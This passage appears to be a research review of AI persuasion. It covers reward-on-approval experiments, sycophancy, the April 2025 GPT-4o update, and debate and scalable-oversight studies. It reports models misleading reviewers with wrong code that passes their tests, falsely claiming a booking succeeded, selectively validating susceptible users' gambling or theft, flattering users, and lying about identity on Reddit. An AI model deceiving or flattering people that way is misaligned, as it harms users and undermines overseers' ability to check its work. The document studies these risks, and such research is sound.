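If speed and length account for much of the models' lead over people, the date at which models overtook people depends partly on the experiments' rules. Older models could also write 300 words in a few seconds, but the GPT-3 studies in the meta-analysis allowed them only one message of fewer than 200 words. Much of the change from parity to a lead could have come from researchers letting models talk for longer and telling them to use facts.

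### Planning around what the listener knows

A persuader can also win by working out what a particular listener knows and wants. Psychologists call this ability to reason about other minds "theory of mind". It is likely to matter more with a careful reviewer than with a voter.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game to test planning theory of mind. The persuader wants the listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, and the listener initially knows only five of the nine. Revealing two particular facts makes the listener prefer the persuader's proposal, but revealing everything makes the listener prefer a different one. The persuader can see what the listener knows and values in the "revealed" version of the game, but has to ask in the "hidden" version.

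In the first experiment, the listener was a program that ignored rhetoric and always chose the best proposal given its information. The persuaders were people and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In later experiments, human listeners first played a role with assigned values and then acted on their own. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Listener | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
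|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

In the hidden version, o3 did no better against the program than random disclosure would have. It revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders and asked fewer questions. With human listeners, however, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3's hidden-version conversations with role-playing listeners would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

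When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, while people could oblige the persuader without losing anything, so the human listeners weren't simply gullible. In the role-playing experiment, they never ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen. People also volunteered information that the program gave only when asked. The researchers excluded more than half the human games, mostly when a listener's opening choice didn't match the listener's values. This left small samples, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

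Even so, the results suggest that persuading ordinary people and getting past a strict evaluator are separate abilities that could grow at different rates. Moore and colleagues add that o3 might have failed because it had trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with an unhelpful partner, not necessarily because it lacked a model of the listener's mind.

Later models do better on a related test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of a simulated building. For example, a model could make a character believe something false about where an object was by letting the character see the object, sending the character out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. On tasks involving false beliefs, the models fell into three distinct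 levels, with two small Claude models at the bottom, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the middle, and GPT-5 at the top.

The scoring could have made those levels look more like steps than they are. A model passed a task only if it achieved every part of the goal, and some goals combined three separate beliefs. Six models from three developers also can't show whether the ability grew smoothly with scale. The results don't contradict o3's failure, because in Slater and colleagues' tasks the model decides what each character sees, so it never has to discover what anyone knows. This resembles Moore and colleagues' revealed version, where o3 also did well.

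### Outside the laboratory

If models are more persuasive than experts, their influence ought to be visible outside the laboratory. The clearest case comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there that used GPT-4o. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of post, GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile. Some of the Zurich accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

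The study was unethical. It also provides little evidence about people who haven't asked for counterarguments, as the forum's users had. But it suggests that laboratory tests can underestimate how persuasive a model is. GPT-4o ranked 20 percentiles higher on the forum than in the laboratory, probably in part because nothing stopped it from inventing a personal history. Ethics rules prevent most researchers from measuring that sort of persuasion.

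Outside the laboratory, large effects are hard to find. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters texted, kept talking for an hour or more. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

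Tadepalli concludes that experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to pay attention to a long conversation and may not hold their views very strongly. Linch similarly gives the experiments less weight than the apparent lack of real-world effects. Counting all forms of social influence, including diplomacy and mass media, Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

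This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Advertisements made with AI don't test any of the advantages that models have in conversation. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and without a control group nobody can know how the Republicans would have done if they had spent less. OpenAI's first report, from 2024, covers much weaker models. The texting campaign is the fairest test of the four, but the chatbot mostly failed to get replies, so we learn very little from it about how well the chatbot argued with people who did reply.

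Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people but argues that getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 by traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. A model can generate arguments for almost nothing, so most of the money must go toward reaching people. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, noting that how many people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is.

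Limited attention helps protect voters from persuasion, but it doesn't protect reviewers, who have to read the work in order to judge it. Reviewers have other defences, since their job is to look for faults and they can often test a claim themselves. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers had a financial reason to resist bad advice and still followed Claude to the wrong answer nearly half the time, but the quiz rules didn't allow them to look anything up.

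## Training experiments in which approval is rewarded

Reviewers are harder to sway than voters reading an argument about foreign aid, who lose nothing by changing their minds and have no right answer to find. A reviewer has a set task, a time limit and an answer that is either right or wrong. Persuasion is easier to measure in reviewers, though, because a researcher who knows the right answers can count how often reviewers approve wrong ones.

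The political experiments also differ in that researchers told the models to persuade, whereas ordinary post-training produces persuasion only as a by-product of rewarding approval.

### Reviewers with three minutes, or ten

Wen and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, comparing how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained on approval. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens and they had only three minutes. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program on their own tests. In both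 tasks, people earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues automated the rewards during training. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programs, they noticed in a pilot study that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This rule agreed with reviewers' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other (0.63).

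| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong work that reviewers approved, rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions and 18.3 for programs, a relative increase of about 60% in both cases.

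Several simpler explanations for the rise in the false positive rate fail. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise doesn't come from reduced effort either. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more errors after the training, so a few gullible reviewers can't account for the average increase.

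Reviewers rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. For the programs, most of the increase in approval came from reviewers who were only 75% sure. For the questions, reviewers accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence, so the cutoff doesn't fully explain the increase.

Training made the wrong programs harder to catch. Before training, they usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards they often passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests, including tests that had never appeared in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried, though it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Its nested loops were also hard to follow, so the reviewer couldn't easily find the fault by reading the code. When answering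 questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers instead of for approval. Those models became more accurate, and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong.

The experiment shows that one training run can greatly change a model's influence on people, but it can't show whether a model ten times the size would have changed more or whether the increase was steady. Each task used a single model with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek Coder for the programs, and people judged its work at only two points in time.

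### When the model can't be right

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem with the question-answering task. During training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Under these conditions, the model could earn approval only by sounding correct.

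The researchers reran the training with the general reward model, gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompt must therefore explain some of the difference.

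Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

Reviewers did approve more wrong answers in the question-answering experiment, but the criticism is right that the setup pushed the model towards persuasion much harder than a careful developer would, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary training. The programming result is more reliable. Training cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions, but the rest were intact, and the reward depended on whether programs ran correctly on two tests. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. There is also some separate evidence that training on ratings can increase both satisfaction and misleading language. For example, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that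 such training brought the share of replies with a perfect rating above 80%, while evasive wording, empty rhetoric and unsupported claims all became more common.

The dispute also suggests that a model might gain little influence over its reviewers while it can still win approval by doing the task better, and gain it much faster once the work becomes too hard for the model to improve and too hard for the reviewers to check. When the model could improve by doing the task properly, training mostly taught it the task, but otherwise any increase in approval had to come from something other than better work.

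### Learning which users to mislead

A model normally knows nothing about the paid reviewer who will judge it, so training can favour only tricks that work on reviewers in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on feedback from users simulated by another language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

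In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another, it played a therapist to people who wanted to hear that their gambling, drinking or stealing was fine, and it learned to agree with them. The starting model had gone through safety training and did almost none of this. Harmful behaviour appeared "within just a few iterations" and then grew more extreme. Each iteration included thousands of simulated conversations, so a change that looks abrupt from one iteration to the next could still have been gradual.

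Most real users presumably don't reward a therapist for praising theft, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of susceptible users and users who preferred good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. In a post about the same experiments, they report that the harm to susceptible users hardly depended on their share of all users, and suggest that the absolute number of examples matters more. An average over all users can therefore hide the harm. If 2% of users were susceptible and a model misled 90% of them and nobody else, it would mislead only 1.8% of users overall.

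The model learned faster when susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue than when it was given a note that the user was gullible. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

In a later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model mostly couldn't tell which users wanted this validation. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and the community decides whether they were at fault. Before this training, the model judged 34% of the posters whom the community had blamed to be not at fault.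 Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points, and it didn't change when there were none.

The model could still distinguish guilty posters from innocent ones as well as before, but it sided more readily with everyone, including people who asked it to be honest. The rate at which it sided with them rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for people who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved much more like Williams and colleagues' therapist. It sided with at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most of the others.

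So the effect of a few susceptible users depends heavily on whether the model can distinguish them from other users. If it can't, Zhang and colleagues' slope implies that a 2% share of susceptible users would raise endorsement by less than one point across all users. If it can, the full effect is limited to the susceptible users.

Standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, mostly failed to detect the change in both experiments. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

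Both experiments used simulated users, and a language model told to act gullible may be much easier to please than a gullible person. They also measured disposition more than ability, since Llama 3 needed no new skill to write that a booking had succeeded. Writing wrong programs that pass a reviewer's tests does take skill, and Wen and colleagues' model seems to have become better at it.

### Sycophancy and model size

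Agreeing with an evaluator is perhaps the simplest way to influence them, and researchers have measured it in models of many sizes. Early results suggested that larger models do it more. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that Google's PaLM models repeated a user's opinions more often as they grew, by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Perez and colleagues had earlier reported sycophancy in Anthropic's models before any post-training, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that this result did not hold for OpenAI's models.

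More recent studies don't show a consistent rise in sycophancy with model size. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models gave in to a user's wrong opinion less often. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that larger Qwen models were more resistant, across sizes from 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, although its five models came from three generations. *SyPS* (2026) found wide differences among models of 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, so size alone is a poor predictor. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the reversal. The PaLM tests asked about matters such as politics and philosophy, where a model can agree with the user without giving a wrong answer. *Claim Framing* used questions with right answers, which larger models are more likely to know.

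One small result points in the opposite direction. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave two models 100 hard arithmetic problems with wrong hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hint, while GPT-5.1 followed it eight times. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24% to 32% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model has to connect its working to the wrong answer in a plausible way, which GPT-3.5 couldn't do on the hard problems. If so, a weak model can look honest only because it can't justify the error. A missing skill like this could produce a threshold, but two models are too few to establish one.

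Approval training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at every stage of training. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. The preference stage raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of models and likewise found that sycophancy usually appeared before post-training, which then raised or lowered it. These findings don't conflict with Williams and colleagues', because the effect of approval training depends heavily on what the ratings reward. But a model's sycophancy isn't, by itself, evidence that approval training caused it.

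### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

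OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation in which a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI didn't separate the effects of these changes, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

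The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured whether users liked the model, which is what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how closely such a reward can match users' reactions. Across ten updates to a chatbot, a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions predicted the rate of such reactions after release with a correlation of 0.95. The paper also warns that this reward, used alone, would mostly favour a positive tone. A trial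 that measures approval can therefore confirm that the training worked without showing whether the answers improved.

OpenAI describes its GPT-4o updates as new post-training, so the change in behavior didn't require a larger model. The change looked sudden to users, but it would have looked sudden even if it had developed gradually, because they saw only the versions before and after it.

### How quickly approval training works

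To tell whether the change is gradual or sudden, researchers have to test copies of a model saved during training, and few have. Zhang and colleagues tested copies saved after 30, 60 and 100 steps. When half the simulated users wanted validation, the share of blamed posters whom the model cleared rose from 34% to between 40% and 42% by step 30. The rise came later when only about a quarter did, first appearing at step 60 or step 100, depending on the random seed.

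The random seed also affected the final result. Two runs that differed only in seed, each with half the users seeking validation, ended 11 and 21 points above the original model among posters who asked for honesty.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) varied the amount of preference data used in training. Sycophancy rose roughly as a power law, with no sudden jump, and took at least 75,000 examples to reach the level of the fully trained model. Training on a small sample of the same data had too little effect to reveal the problem.

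These curves are fairly smooth, though researchers have seen abrupt shifts in other tasks with a wrongly specified reward. Growth that is smooth over training can still be very fast in calendar time. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, a single training run raised the false positive rate by 24 percentage points without a change in model size.

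## Contests before model judges

With 45 paid reviewers, Wen and colleagues compared their models at only two points in training. Researchers can collect many more verdicts if a language model is the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made about 5 million model calls. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used human judges, who spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements.

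Researchers can detect smaller differences when they collect more verdicts. An approval rate based on 100 verdicts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and one based on 10,000 has a margin of about 1 point. Researchers can also strengthen the persuader while keeping the same judge, or test judges of several sizes on the same arguments. They can show a judge the same debate again in the opposite order, because the judge doesn't remember the first reading.

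### Elo ratings

Most of these experiments measure skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's chance of winning is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and A's chance of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 100-point lead gives 64%. Researchers run many contests and choose the ratings that best predict the results. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so researchers can set any one player's rating to zero.

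This is the formula from psychological testing again, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. A persuader that started 400 points behind a fixed judge and gained 100 points with each new version would win 9% of the time, then 15%, 24%, 36%, 50% and 64%. So when the rating grows steadily, the win rate rises fairly gradually. But very low ratings are as hard to measure as very low exact-match scores, because a persuader 800 points behind wins only about one contest in 100.

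### Debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues tested judges with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. In a *debate*, two models that had the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds, and the judge then chose an answer. In a *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Transcripts in both formats were limited to 900 words, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story.

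| Help for the judge | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them by having another model select the most convincing of several candidate arguments (16 in the main tests), much as in the *Levers* experiments. Some debaters also revised their arguments after criticism. The researchers applied these methods in different combinations to four language models, producing 20 debaters of varying strength that competed in a tournament.

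Debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger among debaters with higher ratings. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is correct whenever the copy arguing for the right answer wins. By the Elo formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to a rating gap of about 200 points between them. If better arguments had raised both ratings equally, the gap and the judge's accuracy would have stayed the same. In these debates, better arguments helped the side with the right answer more, so accuracy rose.

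A consultant has no opponent to offset its gains in persuasiveness. If it convinces the judge 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, the judge is correct in 90% of the first cases and 50% of the second, for an average of 70%. If those rates rise to 95% and 75%, the judge's average accuracy falls to 60%, because the judge now rejects only a quarter of the wrong answers. Something similar happened in the experiment. Selecting the most convincing arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and judges became less accurate.

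Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human ratings had made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because similar models took part in the debates, where the side defending the right answer gained more. An opponent who can quote the story presumably limits how much better wording can help a wrong answer. If so, the result depends on the quotations being genuine. The researchers warn that if quotations couldn't be checked, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

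Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. However, higher-rated debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly, and mainly on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the text. Choosing the best of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating but didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. Persuasive skill can therefore grow with little change in the judge's error rate, provided that both debaters have it.

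Giving consultants the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it would in ordinary use, where a model usually defends the answer it would have given itself. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen. Those answers were correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the judge found right and wrong answers about equally convincing.

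A developer could easily miss this kind of failure. If a consultant is right 88% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are right, the judge is correct on about 80% of questions, which looks good, but its false positive rate is 90%. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether agreeing with a position affects how well a model defends it in debate. They asked four models 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded the positions each model gave consistently. In the debates, all four had higher Elo ratings when defending their own positions than when arguing against them. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments from the same model, it tended to rate the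 ones against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues take the ratings as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time regardless of who was debating, so its leanings clearly mattered. If the debaters shared those leanings, they would win more often when defending their own positions even if they argued no better. GPT-5's preference for the opposing arguments fits this explanation. The experiment can't settle the matter, because it used only one judge and had no right answers to check against.

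### A curve with two plateaus

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave separate ratings to the model being overseen, which they call the Houdini, and the model overseeing it, which they call the Guard. They wanted to know how skill at a particular oversight game depends on general ability, which they measured by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. If g is general ability, their proposed curve for skill is

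- E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ when g is at or above g₂

When a model's general ability is below g₁, it is too weak to play the game, so small improvements in general ability don't change its skill. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows.

The table shows a made-up Houdini with g₁ = 1,100, g₂ = 1,300 and α = 4. The last column gives its chance of beating a Guard with a skill rating of 400.

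| General ability | Skill at the game | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 9% |
| 1,100 | 0 | 9% |
| 1,150 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 600 | 76% |
| 1,300 | 800 | 91% |
| 1,400 | 800 | 91% |

A researcher who tested only the first two models would predict no growth, and one who tested only the middle three would see steady improvement. One who tested only the models at 1,100 and 1,300 would report a leap from 9% to 91%. The same curve can therefore look like threshold emergence or smooth scaling. The curve bends but doesn't jump, yet the flat part can't be used to predict where the slope begins or how steep it is.

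Engels and colleagues saw all three parts of the curve, a lower plateau, a rise and an upper plateau, in only one game. Two players take turns counting upwards by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad. Among stronger models, skill rose with general ability until the models found the winning strategy, which is to stop on 1, 6, 11 and 16. This is good evidence that the curve can occur, but the game involves no persuasion, and nobody knows whether persuasion has a perfect strategy that would create an upper plateau.

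### Results for Debate and Mafia

For the oversight games, the researchers used AIC to choose between a straight line and curves with a plateau at one or both ends. In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly against them (the Houdini). Skill rose roughly in a straight line with general ability in both roles, but the line was steeper for the villagers, so in this game general ability helped models detect deception more than it helped them deceive.

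In Debate, a judge (the Guard) had to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters (the Houdinis). On questions about common misconceptions, better models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. Two of the other three question sets gave similar results, and on the third, judge and debater ratings were both mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues attribute the flat line for debaters to the adversarial format, in which both debaters become more persuasive together and their gains largely cancel out. The same could happen in Khan and colleagues' tournament. The flat line therefore doesn't show that persuasion stops improving, and the line might rise for a model that faced the judge alone.

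The range of models is also too narrow to rule out a threshold. Their Arena ratings run from 1,103 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. A plateau below or above that range wouldn't appear. The horizontal axis shows Arena ratings, which reflect users' preferences, so a model that is good at pleasing evaluators would rate higher in "general ability". A graph of persuasive skill against that rating could therefore look smoother than one against training compute.

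The researchers then used the fitted lines to estimate how well *nested oversight* would work, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each would give 64% overall. For a final model 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, the best number of steps gave an estimated success rate of 51.7% in Debate and 13.5% in Mafia.

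The 51.7% figure for debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins in Mafia, so the two figures alone don't show that debate is much safer. Both also extend the fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. This assumes that neither side reaches a plateau in the untested range, but anyone worried about thresholds would want to know whether one does.

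Even so, the framework shows that influence depends on how fast both the persuader and the judge improve. If the persuader gains 100 points per generation and the judge gains 80, the persuader's advantage grows by 20 points per generation. If the developer keeps using the old judge, the advantage grows by 100.

### Are larger judges harder to persuade?

In Khan and colleagues' debates, stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill. Kenton and colleagues also found that judging ability roughly followed general ability. But accuracy is different from resistance to persuasion, and experiments that measure persuadability directly find a less consistent relationship with model size.

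Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, had language models play people with invented biographies and measured their belief in political statements before and after they read an argument. A score of 0 meant no change in belief, and larger changes scored higher. Among the Qwen1.5 chat models, the 1.8-billion-parameter version changed its beliefs little, typically scoring 0.03 to 0.05. The 7-billion version changed most, scoring 0.14 against arguments from a copy of itself, and the 14-billion version scored only 0.01 in the same test. Making the persuader larger had little effect.

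Roy suggests that the 7-billion model could follow complex arguments but lacked the stable beliefs needed to resist them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study tested only one model of each size, and its score ignores direction, so a model that moved away from the argument would count as persuaded. The largest model was also almost fully resistant only to other Qwen models. Against all nine persuaders in the study, the 1.8-billion model was more resistant than the largest.

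Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 20 judge set-ups and 24,000 trials. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Each trial paired arguments by two different advocates, with sides assigned at random. If a judge ignored the quality of the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time, so results further from 50% indicate a more persuadable judge.

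All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. The more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, and the largest advantage for any pair exceeded 90%. Within each closed-model family, larger judges were usually less persuadable, but the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was less persuadable than the one with 32 billion.

Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out why. In one, they reversed the order of the two sides, which shouldn't affect a verdict. In the other, they asked judges to decide a case without arguments, then showed them one argument for the opposite result. The table gives some of their results.

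| Judge | Favoured advocate's average win rate | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Decisions changed by a single argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 62% | 14% | 19% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 62% | 31% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 65% | 20% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 62% | 28% | 81% |

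GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest persuadability scores with two advocates, but it changed its verdict more than half the time when their order was reversed. It seems to have scored low mainly because it couldn't distinguish the better advocate from the worse one. When it saw only one argument, that argument usually persuaded it. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict much less often in both tests, which looks more like real independence.

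The Qwen3 results are harder to explain. The smaller model had consistent preferences in many cases, so it wasn't just choosing at random. In the single-argument test with reasoning on, the larger model changed its decision more often than the smaller one when the prompt contained only the argument (93% vs. 72%), but less often when it also included the model's own earlier decision (69% vs. 78%).

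Khan and colleagues found that stronger judges produced a wider spread of debater ratings, because they were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. In a debate where the truth is easier to defend, responding to the quality of the arguments makes a judge more accurate. A weak judge gives similar ratings to good and bad persuaders, so a researcher using one could record a plateau even while the persuaders were improving.

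### Model judges as substitutes for people

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2023) that strong model judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. The 2026 paper also notes that these judges are biased towards answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. A high overall rate of agreement can hide rare failures, such as the few answers persuasive enough to fool model judges but not people.

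Khan and colleagues' human judges outperformed the model judge by 12 points in debate and 24 in consultancy, so the model was much more vulnerable when it heard only one side. The difference may be smaller with newer models, but it hasn't clearly gone away. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models, all about scientific and technological discoveries. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

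Models and people may also rank persuaders differently. In a study by Suttle and Lillis, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so human judgement isn't a very reliable standard either.

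The most worrying mismatch over the shape of growth is in the Qwen1.5 family. In the *Levers* experiments, the persuasive effect on people nearly tripled between the 1.8-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion one. The effect on Roy's model audience barely grew over the same range of sizes. The post-training, topics and measures also differed, so the audience may not be the reason. But a researcher who had only the results from the model audience would have missed a large and fairly smooth rise in influence over people.

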